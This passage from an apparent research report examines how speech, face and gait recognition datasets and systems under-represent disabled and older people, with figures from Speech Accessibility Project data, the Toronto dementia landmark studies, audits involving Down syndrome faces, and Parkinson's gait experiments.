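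The project then recruited people with Down syndrome, ALS, cerebral palsy or stroke until December 2025. The Speech Accessibility Project's *Conduct research through the project* lists 1,090 hours of recordings from about 1,130 people in the current package. The project also reports that about 2,000 people had sent in recordings by the end of September 2025. The table shows speakers' conditions in Euphonia's training set, the copy of the Illinois data that Muller and colleagues analysed in 2026, and the hidden test sets of a 2026 competition that used the Illinois data.

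| Condition | Euphonia, training speakers | Speech Accessibility Project, 2026 | Competition's hidden tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 148 | 420 | 13 |
| ALS | 224 | 311 | 66 |
| Cerebral palsy | 105 | 240 | 58 |
| Down syndrome | 148 | 165 | 32 |
| Stroke | not given | 97 | 24 |

Labelled categories can help a project find people even if they describe those people badly. The Illinois project successfully used them as recruitment targets, and people with Parkinson's now make up about a third of its speakers. Martin and colleagues set no such targets when they extended Euphonia to four more languages. They left recruitment to partner organisations and got 76 Japanese speakers, 38 Spanish, 14 French and four Hindi. They concluded that a larger effort would need a specific goal for each under-represented language.

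The Speech Accessibility Project describes its 2026 competition data as balanced by condition, although the copy in the table has over four times as many people with Parkinson's as with stroke. The mix of conditions in a test set also affects the score. People with Parkinson's supplied about three-quarters of the test speech in the 2025 competition, but they were only 13 of the 193 hidden test speakers in 2026. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) entered the later competition and calculated, in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, that if their own test speakers had the same mix of conditions as the hidden sets, their character error rate would rise from 6.09 to 6.79 per cent with no change to the system.

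The Illinois speakers all speak English, and other languages have far fewer recordings. In the 61 collections that Muller and colleagues combined, 165 of the 166 speakers with Down syndrome came from the Illinois project. Of the 695 speakers with Parkinson's, all but one spoke a European language. A developer in Chennai or Nairobi would have almost no recordings for building a system to recognise Parkinson's speech in a local language.

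### Walks

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, usually from their silhouettes in video. The largest datasets with known ages come from Osaka University. OU-LP Age has 63,846 people aged 2 to 90, and OU-MVLP has 10,307 people aged 2 to 87, filmed from 14 angles. These age ranges are much wider than those in the face datasets. However, OU-LP Age has only one video of each person, and teaching software to recognise somebody takes at least two, so the dataset is useful for estimating age but of little use for identification.

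*Gait Recognition in the Wild* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes the GREW benchmark, which covers 26,345 people filmed by 882 cameras in ordinary surroundings. Its labels record each person's gender, age group, clothing and anything they were carrying. Everyone over 60 is in one age group, so a hiker of 61 has the same age label as a woman of 88 who leans on a walking frame.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues also list 23 other gait datasets and the factors that vary in each. These include camera angle, bags, clothes, shoes, lighting, walking speed, direction, walking surface and, in one case, age. None of the datasets, including GREW, has impairment or the use of a walking aid among its listed factors, so a person with a walking stick might be labelled as carrying an object.

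The omission fits the way engineers think about biometrics. *Gait Recognition Based on Deep Learning* (dos Santos, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual conditions for a usable characteristic, including that everyone has it and that it changes little over time. If you assume that a walk meets those conditions, it makes sense to vary people's coats and bags. Some people in GREW probably do limp or use sticks, since the cameras filmed whoever passed, but without a label nobody can count them or check whether the software recognises them. Researchers have recorded the walks of people with Parkinson's, and Kamikubo and colleagues include such datasets in their review, but the accessibility datasets that give ages are tiny compared with GREW.

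### How recruitment selects people

A street camera misses people who rarely go out. Speech projects select people differently, because they ask them to record themselves at home. *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked for the first Illinois volunteers, all of whom had Parkinson's.

A volunteer had to find the project's website, leave contact details and meet a speech therapist online. The therapist checked the volunteer's speech, internet connection and ability to keep background noise down, and then whether their movement and thinking would let them use the software. The volunteer then used their own equipment to record 350 to 400 phrases and answer 50 to 80 questions in about four sentences each. To make this easier, the project let relatives help, let people record whenever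 they liked, and provided a synthetic voice to read the phrases aloud for anyone unable to read them. It also offered easier phrases, and a version without open questions for people with severely impaired speech.

All 253 people who had recorded by October 2023 read the phrases from a screen, at a level meant for 15- or 16-year-olds, and none used those alternatives. This suggests that people who needed the alternatives were not taking part. However, Parkinson's affects reading less than some other conditions do, and the project wrote simpler phrases with Down syndrome in mind.

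The screening seems to have excluded hardly anyone for trouble with technology. Of the 746 people who registered, the therapists turned away 463, all because their speech was within normal limits, and approved the other 283. Thirty of those approved had not recorded anything by the time of the count, though some may still have been planning to. If difficulty with technology kept people out, it mostly did so before registration, because they never saw the website or did not feel able to register. The project's figures don't include these people, and some people stay away for other reasons, such as privacy.

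People with several impairments probably drop out most, because the obstacles add up. If poor eyesight, shaky hands and tiredness each stopped one volunteer in five, independently, four-fifths of the people with one of these problems would finish, but only about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of those with all three. Tobin and colleagues warn that making even a few recordings of their own voice to improve a system may be hard for people whose condition affects literacy, dexterity, cognition or stamina.

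Mankoff and colleagues wrote that unfamiliarity with technology complicates impairment. It also affects who is in the data. The bank's customer is a good candidate for recording if she is 60, owns a laptop and has a daughter with the patience to help. If she is 82, lives alone and has arthritis as well as slurred speech, she probably won't be recorded. Adding a "stroke" category to the dataset would not change that, but sending somebody to her home with a microphone might.

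### Labels that make a dataset look more inclusive

Counting speakers by diagnosis can overstate how much unusual speech a dataset contains. The therapists in Illinois judged that 62 per cent of the volunteers with Parkinson's had normal speech. If the project had accepted everyone with a diagnosis, it would have had nearly three times as many "Parkinson's speakers", most of them with normal speech. Muller and colleagues found that 21 of the 102 people with ALS in an Italian collection had no measurable speech impairment. Many of the collections they combined lack the published detail needed to check this.

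Even after screening, most of the Illinois recordings are easy to understand. The therapists rated speech on scales from 1 (least impaired) to 7, and accepted people who scored above 1 for either intelligibility or naturalness. According to *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026), the intelligibility ratings in the 2025 competition data are heavily concentrated at 1, while the naturalness ratings are more evenly spread. Many speakers therefore sound unusual but are clear enough to follow. They belong in the data, but the headline figure of more than 500 people with impaired speech suggests recordings that are harder to understand than most of these are.

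The Illinois project's "Parkinson's" group includes people with rarer related diseases, who may have stiff or poorly coordinated speech instead of the quiet, flat speech typical of Parkinson's. The project accepts each person's own account of their diagnosis because it aims to improve speech recognition, not to do medical research. Zheng and colleagues mention speakers who talked extremely fast or extremely slowly, and seven who stuttered at great length.

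Severity labels would help to separate these people, but most are missing. In the copy that Muller and colleagues analysed, only 188 of the 1,236 Illinois speakers had a severity rating. One set of 11,218 rated recordings, described in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), included none from people who had had a stroke. In *Can we reconstruct a dysarthric voice with the large speech model Parler* (2025), the researchers chose speakers with ALS and cerebral palsy from the Illinois data but had to drop those without ratings, which left 22 people. They also used software to guess each speaker's gender from the voice, because the project does not release it.

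Combining datasets does not solve this. Of the 61 collections that Muller and colleagues assembled, 46 had no severity labels, and the labels in the other 15 measured different things. In some, listeners reported how much they could understand, in others patients rated themselves, and in two software produced the labels. Even the collections that measured intelligibility used different scales and cut-off points. "Moderate" in one collection may be "mild" in another, and no group of people has taken enough of the tests to allow conversion between them.

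Age and accent labels are even harder to get. The Speech Accessibility Project publishes age, gender, race and region only as totals, to protect the speakers, according to its *FAQ on using our data*. An outside developer with the full set of recordings therefore has labels for each speaker's condition and a few speakers' severity, but none for age or accent. Without those two of the four labels, she cannot count how many of the previous section's 480 cells are empty or balance her training data across them.

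Wide age groups have a similar effect to wide diagnoses. A developer can truthfully say that 15 per cent of the people in a dataset are "over 60" when none of them is over 70. Park and colleagues found face datasets whose top age group was "over 60", and one where it was "31 and above". Another dataset sorted 1,010 celebrities into "young" and "old" without giving their ages. Park and colleagues recommend recording exact ages where possible and otherwise using the same age groups as a national census, which would at least let people compare datasets.

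### Counting people and measuring errors

Dataset audits do not test the software, and Park and colleagues say they did not examine how models trained on these faces perform for older people. They cite a NIST report that found more false matches among older adults, but false matches have many possible causes, and the audit cannot show that missing older faces are one of them.

A small share of the data can also make a difference. Adding about 1,000 hours of Euphonia's recordings to roughly 100,000 hours of other speech cut Google's word error rate on impaired speech by a third. An auditor who saw only the proportions would have expected very little improvement. A large share doesn't show that the data will help if most of the recordings are of people the software already understood.

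## Face experiments: dementia, Down syndrome and facial difference

To find out whether adding underrepresented people to the training data reduces errors, researchers have to test a system on disabled or older people, retrain it with more of them, and test it again. The fullest experiments of this kind on faces come from Babak Taati and colleagues at the Toronto Rehabilitation Institute, who studied how well systems locate facial landmarks in people with dementia. There is much less evidence on identifying people by their faces.

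### Seven landmark detectors and 86 older people

The Toronto group wanted software that could detect pain in the faces of care home residents who could no longer say they were hurting. Such software has to locate the brows, eyes and mouth before it can read their small movements. Taati, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations*, found that landmark detectors performed worse on older adults with dementia than on cognitively healthy older adults. In the same year, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, extended the test to seven detectors and to side views, and tried retraining. Those detectors are now old and their scores are outdated, but the effect of retraining on the gap is still relevant.

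The pictures came from videos of people who lay on a bed and then moved while a physiotherapist looked for painful areas. Of the 102 people in the videos, the researchers kept the 86 with good enough pictures. Forty-four were cognitively healthy, and 42 lived in long-term care with varying degrees of dementia. They took eight frontal pictures of each person, one at rest and seven covering different levels of pain, and marked 68 points on each by hand. A detector succeeded on a picture if its error over the 68 points was at most 5 per cent of the face's diagonal, which is a little over a centimetre on a life-size face with a 25-centimetre diagonal.

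All seven detectors did worse on people with dementia, by 8.5 to 21.5 percentage points. MDM had the highest success rate on healthy faces, 91.8 per cent, but also the widest gap, succeeding on only 70.2 per cent of the dementia pictures. A developer who chose a detector by its score on healthy people would have picked MDM. The gaps were larger around the mouth, eyes and nose than along the jaw and brows. In side views, no detector succeeded on even half of either group's pictures.

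Neither study tested identification, so neither shows that face recognition fails people with dementia, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that it does. Misplacing the mouth can cause errors in later steps, but recognition software often needs only a few points to straighten a face, and a picture can fail the 68-point test because of the jawline alone.

### What retraining changed

Asgarian and colleagues then trained four of the detectors on the Toronto pictures. They retrained three of them (AAM, CLNF and CFSS) from scratch and fine-tuned the fourth, a neural network called FAN, by adjusting only its last part. They tested each detector on one person at a time, after training it on the other 85 people, about half of whom had dementia. The table gives the percentage of pictures on which each detector succeeded, with the gap in percentage points.

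| Detector | Healthy, before | Dementia, before | Gap | Healthy, after | Dementia, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN | 81.5 | 61.9 | 19.6 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 5.8 |
| AAM | 87.8 | 71.7 | 16.1 | 94.3 | 83.9 | 10.4 |
| CLNF | 71.9 | 63.4 | 8.5 | 87.8 | 75.9 | 11.9 |
| CFSS | 80.1 | 65.8 | 14.3 | 56.5 | 36.9 | 19.6 |

Asgarian and colleagues conclude that retraining can improve results for both groups but cannot reduce the gap between them. Their own figures don't fully support this. FAN's gap fell by more than two-thirds, and after fine-tuning it did better on people with dementia than it had on healthy people before. AAM's gap fell by about a third. CLNF improved for both groups, but more for the healthy one. CFSS got worse for both, possibly because the researchers had replaced its original training pictures with fewer than 700 new ones, a problem that has little to do with dementia.

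By one way of counting, the researchers are right. Before fine-tuning, FAN failed on 128 of the 336 dementia pictures and 65 of the 352 healthy ones. Afterwards it failed on 33 and 14. Failures fell by roughly three-quarters in both groups, but slightly more among healthy people, so FAN's failure rate for people with dementia rose from 2.1 to 2.5 times the rate for healthy people. The ratio rose for AAM and CLNF too. For a care home resident with dementia, the fall from 38 failures in 100 to 10 matters most. But a regulator checking whether the software treats the two groups alike would have to conclude that it still doesn't.

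Fine-tuning also made FAN less accurate around the eyes, which the whole-face score does not show. Its success rate there fell from 96.4 to 87.5 per cent for people with dementia and from 99.4 to 94.9 per cent for healthy people, while its placing of the nose and jaw improved greatly. Pain detection depends on recognising when someone is screwing up their eyes, so for that purpose the loss outweighs the gain.

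Before retraining, FAN succeeded on the jaw in only one picture in five. The rate was the same in both groups, so dementia can hardly explain it. The people who marked FAN's original training pictures probably placed the points along the jaw differently from the Toronto annotators, and retraining taught FAN the Toronto annotators' habits along with the Toronto faces. Some of the improvement would then come from FAN placing points where the test's annotators did.

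In the experiment with the most data, Asgarian and colleagues also mixed the Toronto pictures with 3,148 photographs from the web, mostly of children and young people, and 2,951 images of people with an injured shoulder. The gap stayed large for nearly every mixture and detector. The exceptions were two versions of CLNF, both trained on the Toronto and shoulder pictures together, for which the gap was no longer statistically significant.

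These results are about adding people to the training data, not adding categories. The researchers used the label "dementia" only to count errors, and the detectors never saw it. No one varied how many people with dementia were in the training pictures. The Toronto pictures added older people, hospital lighting, faces in pain and faces seen from a bed at the same time, and the healthy group also gained from most of these additions. To test whether there were too few faces of people with dementia in particular, an experiment would hold everything else constant and add ten, twenty and forty people with dementia in turn.

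### Why a group called "dementia" may stay hard

At most eight of the 33 pictures on which FAN still failed can be of the same person, so the failures could come from as few as five of the 42 people, or from most of them. Asgarian and colleagues did not report results for each person. They also tested significance on the errors of individual pictures, which makes the evidence look stronger than a sample of 86 people can support. If the failures do come from a few people, the problem resembles the one with Parkinson's speech, where software did well for most speakers and very badly for some.

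That would not be surprising, because dementia is a group of diseases. In dementia with Lewy bodies, the face often becomes stiff and shows little expression, as in Parkinson's. Strokes cause another kind, and may leave one side of the face drooping. Someone with early Alzheimer's disease may look no different from a healthy person. *AI-Based Facial Emotion Analysis for Early and Differential Diagnosis of Dementia* (2025) describes a project that aims to tell the diseases apart by these differences in expression. If 42 people are divided among three or four diseases and two or three stages, each combination has only about four to seven people. What a detector learns from a drooping face may also be of no use on a stiff one.

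The two groups differed in more than dementia. In a slightly larger selection from the same videos, the healthy people were 75.5 years old on average and lived at home, while those with dementia averaged 82.5 and lived in institutions. Some of the gap may therefore come from age, lost teeth or the way frail people hold their heads.

Retraining worked better for facial palsy, a weakness or paralysis of the muscles on one or both sides of the face, which is a better-defined problem. In *Automatic Facial Landmark Localization in Clinical Populations*, Guarin, Taati and two colleagues fine-tuned a landmark detector on growing numbers of photographs. Eight photographs of one patient were enough to improve it significantly for other patients. It performed best with 320 photographs of 40 patients, and adding more did not help. The researchers conclude that 40 people are enough to remove the bias,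 though Taati also co-authored work concluding that retraining cannot close the gap.

The two can be reconciled. Many patients share the same pattern, half a face that does not move, so a few examples help a lot. A curve that levels off shows that more photographs of this kind have stopped helping, but errors may still be higher than on healthy faces. Guarin also found that a model fine-tuned on one annotator's marks was biased against other annotators, and that averaging several people's marks reduced the effect, which supports the suspicion about the jaw.

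*Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* describes software that recognised six gestures, such as a smile, with an overall accuracy of 90.25 per cent, ranging from 83.52 to 97.12. Its developers concluded that any such system has to take account of how severe a patient's paralysis is. They could have done this with a severity label or by comparing each patient's face with the same face at rest.

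### Comparing each face with itself

The Toronto group took that second course when it built its pain detector. The detector estimates a score that clinicians already use, the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index:

pain = brow lowering + the larger of (cheek raising, eyelid tightening) + the larger of (nose wrinkling, upper lip raising) + eyes closed

Closed eyes score 0 or 1, and each of the others scores from 0 to 5, so the total ranges from 0 to 16. An 84-year-old woman's brow may have sunk and her cheeks creased with age. Even when she is comfortable and has her eyes open, software trained on younger faces might score her brow 2 and her cheeks 1. Her total of 3 would exceed the group's alarm threshold of 2. Trained human raters avoid this mistake because they get used to a person's resting face.

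Rezaei, Moturu and colleagues (2021), in *Unobtrusive Pain Monitoring in Older Adults with Dementia*, gave their software the same advantage, a reference picture of each person when they are not in pain. The software estimates the difference in pain score between that picture and the one to be judged. In a care home, staff would take the reference picture when a resident arrives. The researchers trained the detector on videos of 95 older people, 48 of them with severe dementia, and 25 younger adults with shoulder injuries.

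To test whether the improvement came from comparing each person with their own reference picture, the researchers trained another version on pairs in which the reference picture showed someone else. For people with dementia, the correlation between the software's scores and the human raters' was 0.48 when training used the person's own reference picture and 0.32 when it used someone else's. For healthy older people, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.36. The improvement required another picture of each person, but no diagnosis or additional people.

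Whether it closed the gap depends on the measure. The table compares single pictures with 20-second stretches of video, which are closer to how a nurse judges pain. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of painful moments that trigger an alarm. A perfect score is 1.

| Measure | Dementia, one picture | Healthy, one picture | Dementia, 20 seconds | Healthy, 20 seconds |
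|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human raters | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| F1 score for detecting pain | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Rezaei and colleagues write that analysing longer stretches of video closed the gap, and on correlation it more than closed. On F1, which is closer to what a nurse waiting for an alarm needs, the detector still did worse for people with dementia. Over 20 seconds it did no better for them than OpenFace, a free program that scored 0.64. Some of the difficulty lies in the faces rather than the software. On single pictures, F1 agreement between two trained raters was 0.90 for healthy people and 0.74 for people with dementia, which limits how closely software can be expected to match their ratings.

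The scores also leave out the hardest pictures. The researchers used FAN to straighten each face and discarded pictures in which the software found no face or the person had turned too far away, which left 65 per cent of the frames. They also picked reference pictures that human raters had scored as free of pain, which a resident who arrives with an untreated broken hip does not have.

Setting a personal baseline shifts work onto the person it is meant to help. *AdaptaFace* (2026) describes interviews with people with impaired facial muscles who might control a computer with facial gestures. They had trouble making the standard gestures, and one said the software missed expressions "unless I exaggerate them, which is tiring". They did not object to adapting the software to themselves, but they found repeated calibration exhausting, especially when their faces differed from day to day. Those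 whose movements differed most from the standard often had to work hardest.

### Faces over 75

The Toronto group tested its pain detector on synthetic faces. In *SynPAIN*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make 5,355 pairs of portraits, each pair showing one invented person with a neutral and an expressive face. About half the people were aged 20 to 35 and half 75 to 93, in five ethnic groups. The dataset, together with a few videos, cost less than 800 dollars to make.

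They first ran FaceReader, a commercial program that measures facial movements. It failed to find a face in 6.84 per cent of the older portraits and 1.16 per cent of the younger ones. The older set contained slightly more faces in pain, which FaceReader also handles badly, but this explains little of the gap. If age made no difference, the mix of expressions would give failure rates of about 4.4 per cent for the older set and 4.0 per cent for the younger. Skin colour mattered more than age. FaceReader missed 11.4 per cent of Black faces and 1.0 per cent of white ones. Among Black faces in pain, it missed 29.9 per cent. The pictures were clear and front-facing, so FaceReader would probably miss more faces in photographs taken in a badly lit bedroom.

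The pain detector did worse on older faces too, although older people had supplied most of its training pictures. Given one face in pain and one not in pain, it scored the face in pain higher 73 per cent of the time for young faces and 66 per cent of the time for old ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The larger test also showed a gap between men (67 per cent) and women (75 per cent) that was barely visible in the group's earlier test on 95 people.

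The researchers then trained new detectors on the generated faces alone. On old faces, the detector trained only on young faces scored 0.695, the one trained on both ages scored 0.692, and the one trained only on old faces scored 0.643. If missing data were the problem, as is usually assumed, the detector trained only on old faces should have scored highest. Wrinkles may make the signs of pain harder to learn, or the generator may draw pain less consistently on old faces. Either way, training on faces like those of the people the software will serve was not enough here.

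Adding the 2,895 older invented people to about 226,000 real pictures slightly improved results on real older adults. Average precision, a measure suited to rare events such as pain, rose from 0.345 to 0.369. The measure used above rose from 0.775 to 0.778, which could be chance, and for people with dementia it fell from 0.787 to 0.778. Taati and colleagues plan to add invented faces with the effects of stroke, Parkinson's and Bell's palsy, a common cause of facial paralysis. An image generator can draw a palsied face only as well as its own training pictures allow, so the shortage of such faces may move to the generator's training data.

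### Guessing the age and gender of people with Down syndrome

People with Down syndrome share some facial features, so photographs of them are useful for testing what happens when a whole group looks unlike most of the training data. Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, collected 200 photographs of people with the syndrome from web searches and stock-image sites. They ran two commercial programs, Amazon's Rekognition and ClarifAI, on these and on 200 photographs from a dataset of famous people, and compared the results.

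Amazon's program correctly classified the gender of 93 per cent of the people with Down syndrome and 97 per cent of the others. For ClarifAI the figures were 91 and 98 per cent. Nearly all of the difference was among males. Both programs classified 85 per cent of the males with Down syndrome correctly, against 94 per cent (Amazon) and 97 per cent (ClarifAI) of the other males, while Amazon's made no mistakes on women and girls with the syndrome. Every misclassified male with Down syndrome was a child or a teenager. Boys' faces are presumably harder to classify in general, and the two sets were not matched for the number of boys at each age, so some of the difference may be due to age rather than Down syndrome.

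The gap widened when only answers with at least 99 per cent confidence were accepted, as Amazon recommends to customers for sensitive uses. Amazon's program then gave a correct answer for 90 per cent of males without Down syndrome but only 66 per cent of those with it. ClarifAI's figures were 75 and 60 per cent. A strict threshold is meant to protect people from errors, but it leaves more males with Down syndrome without an answer. It also lets some errors through, since about 5 per cent of the guesses about this group were wrong but still met the threshold.

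On age, the overall scores show no disadvantage for people with Down syndrome. Amazon's program put 52 per cent of them in the right age band, against 45 per cent of people without it, and ClarifAI scored 48 and 49 per cent. But the two groups' errors differed. Of the 86 people with Down syndrome aged 20 to 49 whose ages the researchers knew, ClarifAI put 22 in a band under 20, compared with two of the 76 others of the same ages. A website that checks ages this way would take many adults with Down syndrome for children, and an audit that reported only the share of correct answers would miss the problem.

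*Invisible No More* (2024), a smaller audit by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, found a similar pattern. It used the free program DeepFace to compare 20 people with Down syndrome and 20 without. Eticas reports age inaccuracies of 7.19 per cent for the first group and 4.45 per cent for the second, with individual estimates wrong by as much as 21 years. Forty people are too few to say how large the difference is.

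Rondina and colleagues think under-representation in the training data is the most likely cause, and they may well be right. But Amazon and ClarifAI do not publish their training data, and nobody retrained either program, so the study shows that the programs fail without testing whether more representative data would fix them. The researchers also doubt that software should guess these things about anyone, however accurate it becomes.

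### Can the software tell people apart?

Two studies did test identification, and their results conflict. For *Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome* (2024), Rathgeb, Ibsen and colleagues collected at least five pictures each of 98 people with the syndrome. Recognition was considerably worse for them than for people in ordinary datasets, mainly because the software more often mistook two different people for the same person. Mankoff and colleagues predicted this failure, in which software recognises the impairment instead of the individual.

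*AI Fairness for People with Disabilities: Investigating Facial Recognition System Performance*, a paper published by the International Business Information Management Association (IBIMA) that shares only its main title with Trewin's, reports the opposite result. It covers 100 people with various disabilities, each with seven to ten pictures from YouTube videos and websites. The researchers tested three recognition models on these pictures and on two standard sets of celebrity and news photographs. Two models, VggFace and FaceNet, performed about as well on the disabled people as on the standard sets, which the researchers interpreted as no evidence of bias. The summary of results omits ArcFace, the newest of the three models.

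The difference may come from who was in each group. Two people with Down syndrome resemble each other more than two strangers usually do, so software that compares their faces may confuse them. A woman with Down syndrome and a man with achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism that affects the face, don't have that resemblance. A set of 100 people with many different disabilities therefore contains few similar pairs, so the software would make few of these errors on it even if it often confused similar faces.

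Averaging also hides failures to recognise people, because many disabled people have faces like anyone else's. If the software rejected ten of the 100 people a fifth of the time and the other 90 one time in a hundred, the group's average would be 2.9 per cent. That could pass for an ordinary difference between two sets of photographs, since pictures from the same video share the lighting, the haircut and the day, and are easier to match than news photographs taken years apart. The label "Down syndrome" was narrow enough to find this problem, but "disabled" is too broad. Neither study retrained a model, so whether more faces with Down syndrome would stop the confusion remains untested.

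There is even less evidence on other facial differences. Clark, a surgeon, summarises a 2025 study by Rozatto and colleagues that compared pictures of 24 patients before and after surgery to realign both jaws. When patients had a neutral expression, the surgery made no significant difference to face recognition. When they smiled, it made a significant difference only for the 12 patients whose lower jaw had protruded. The neutral result is reassuring for passport photographs, which show neutral faces, but a study of 24 people could not detect a small effect. People with burns, scars and conditions present from birth tell Face Equality International, a campaigning alliance, that software fails to find their faces, but there seem to be no controlled tests of how well software identifies such faces.

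### What official tests leave out

A review published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, included "disability" among its search terms. It ended up with 23 papers on bias in biometric systems, which covered race, age and gender but not disability.

The US standards institute NIST runs the most influential tests of face recognition. Grother, who works on them, lists the current ones in slides from 2026, including tests of telling twins apart, spotting a photograph that blends two people's faces, estimating age and finding people in video. None is for disability. NIST's 2019 report on demographic differences broke errors down by sex, age, and race or country of birth, so an algorithm that failed most people with facial palsy could rank near the top without NIST being able to tell.

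Good average results make such a failure harder to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports an error rate of about one in 1,000 in NIST's tests under controlled conditions with a cooperative person, as when someone unlocks a phone. If the software failed for a tenth of customers with Down syndrome, that rate would barely change, but a separate test on 30 volunteers with the syndrome would very probably reveal the problem.

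## Gait and body experiments: where the evidence is thin and mixed

No large test of gait identification in disabled people seems to exist. Researchers have tried gait identification on 23 people with Parkinson's disease in a laboratory, and have measured how much accuracy falls when healthy people change their shoes or carry a heavy bag. In experiments on an earlier step, finding a body and its joints in a picture, adding images of wheelchair users to the training data has brought large gains.

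### How software recognises a walk

Gait recognition works from a distance and without the person's cooperation, which dos Santos and colleagues count among its advantages over other biometrics. This also means that a person the software mistakes for someone else may never find out. The two main forms of data are outlines of the body and the movements of a body model, such as a skeleton of joints, according to *Uniqueness of gait kinematics in a cohort study*.

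Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Lightweight Pathological Gait Recognition Approach Based on a New Gait Template*, describe how to process outlines. Their software sorts walks by disease, but identification systems often use the same kind of template. The software finds the person in each frame of a video, crops the picture, turns it into a white silhouette on black and scales it to a standard size. It then looks for the walking cycle, which runs from the moment one foot lands to the moment the same foot lands again. A silhouette is widest when the legs are apart and narrowest when they pass each other, so the software tracks its width divided by its height and counts two successive narrow points as half a cycle. Then it averages the silhouettes over the cycle:

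template value at a pixel = (frames in which the body covers the pixel) ÷ (frames in the cycle)

In a cycle of 30 frames, the chest covers the same pixels in every frame, so they score 1. A pixel that the swinging shin crosses in six frames scores 0.2. To identify someone, the system compares the new template with stored ones and accepts a match that is close enough, much as the bank's voice check does.

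Several of these stages assume two legs, regular steps and no walking aid. When a man pushes his own wheelchair, his legs don't swing, so the software can't count steps from changes in width. A walking frame always fills the space in front of the body, which hides part of the change. Averaging works if each cycle resembles the next, but some people with Parkinson's take short, hurried steps and then freeze. A silhouette does not separate a stick from a leg, so a woman who uses a stick only on bad days has two different templates. Skeleton systems avoid some of these problems, but a common scheme of 17 body points includes two knees and two ankles, which not everyone has. These weaknesses follow from how the methods work, and nobody seems to have measured how often each one causes an error.

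### How many people walk differently

Gait disorders are common in old age. Mahlknecht, Kiechl and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence and Burden of Gait Disorders in Elderly Men and Women*, examined 488 people aged 60 to 97 who lived at home in northern Italy, and found that 32.2 per cent had impaired gait. In the same survey, according to the clinical guide *Gait disorders in adults and the elderly*, about 10 per cent of people in their sixties had a gait disorder, as did more than 60 per cent of those over 80. The guide adds that rates are likely to be much higher in nursing homes.

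*Description of spatio-temporal gait parameters in elderly people* cites another estimate, 25 per cent at ages 70 to 74 and nearly 60 per cent at 80 to 84. The study, of people aged 65 to 90, found that those over 75 walked more slowly, with shorter and wider steps, and that frailty, multiple illnesses and taking several medicines also affected gait.

An age band is a poor guide to how someone walks. In the Italian survey, 38.3 per cent of people aged 80 or over still walked normally, so a label such as "over 80" would group them with people who shuffle, sway or drag a foot. A diagnosis would not always distinguish these gaits either, because about a third of the patients had more than one neurological cause.

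Some evidence suggests that accuracy varies with age. Researchers tested silhouette-based recognition on 1,035 people aged 2 to 94 from one of the Osaka collections and found that accuracy differed between age groups, which they linked to how mature people's walking was. But since gait datasets rarely record impairment, we can't tell from a gap between age groups whether the software is less accurate for older people in general or only for those who have a gait disorder.

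### Twenty-three people with Parkinson's

Troisi Lopez, Sorrentino and colleagues (2022), in *The kinectome*, compared 23 people who had Parkinson's with 23 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. They stuck 21 reflective markers to each person's skin and tracked them with eight infrared cameras as the person walked in a straight line at their own pace. Everyone walked twice on the same day, and each recording lasted about two seconds.

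For every pair of markers, the researchers calculated how closely their accelerations rose and fell together. Twenty-one markers make 210 pairs, so each walk became 210 numbers, which they called a kinectome. They did the same for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and for each direction of movement. They then compared each person's first recording with the second recordings of everyone in the same group. The method succeeded if the person's own second recording was the most similar.

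The method succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time for both groups on every measure, and the researchers reported overall accuracy above 99 per cent. In a group of 23, one failure lowers the success rate by more than four percentage points, so the method failed for at most one person on any measure. But with so few people, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12 per cent.

On three of the six measures, the patients were less alike than the healthy people. The researchers found no difference between the groups in how closely a person's two recordings matched. These results partly weaken and partly support the argument about categories. Suppose two recordings of one person have a similarity of 0.90 in either group, while two healthy strangers score 0.60 and two strangers with Parkinson's score 0.50. The patients are easier to tell apart, because the gap is 0.40 instead of 0.30.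 But it is also harder to predict how someone walks from knowing that they have Parkinson's than from knowing that they are healthy. A developer who adds a "Parkinson's" category would therefore need more people in it than in the healthy group to cover the range.

The result also conflicts with Mankoff and colleagues' warning that software may recognise the impairment instead of the person, as seemed to happen with the faces of people with Down syndrome. In this experiment, people who shared a diagnosis varied more, so whether people in one category are easy to confuse seems to depend on the impairment and on what the system measures.

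Identifying the patients took more information, though. When the researchers ranked the 210 links by how well they distinguished people in each group, identification passed 99 per cent with about 12 links for the healthy people and about 30 for the patients. A system that learned from healthy walkers might therefore drop features needed to identify people with Parkinson's. The experiment could not reveal this failure, because its method compares recordings directly instead of learning from training data.

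The study also did not test the conditions a camera at a door would face. The patients were off their medication for both recordings, so the test missed any change between doses, and the second recording came too soon to show change over months or years. All the patients had had the disease for less than ten years, and the study excluded people with the most severe symptoms. Nobody had to turn, pass through a doorway or walk in a coat, and markers on bare skin give far cleaner data than video of a clothed person.

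Many datasets of unusual walks are even less realistic. Li and colleagues point out that several contain healthy people imitating an impairment. Their software sorted the walks in one such dataset by type with 98.69 per cent accuracy. People who imitate a disorder probably all copy its textbook form, so they fit the categories well. Li and colleagues note that real patients with the same disease each move differently.

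### Changed shoes and a heavy briefcase

Research on healthy people shows how systems perform when a person's walk no longer matches the stored one. *Moonwalk* (Liberman, Levy and colleagues, 2024), a project at Apple, used the motion sensor in wireless headphones to recognise the wearer. A new user first walks for at least ten seconds to create a stored template, and a neural network trained on 50 people's walks compares ten-second stretches of movement. At the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates were equal, both were 2.3 per cent.

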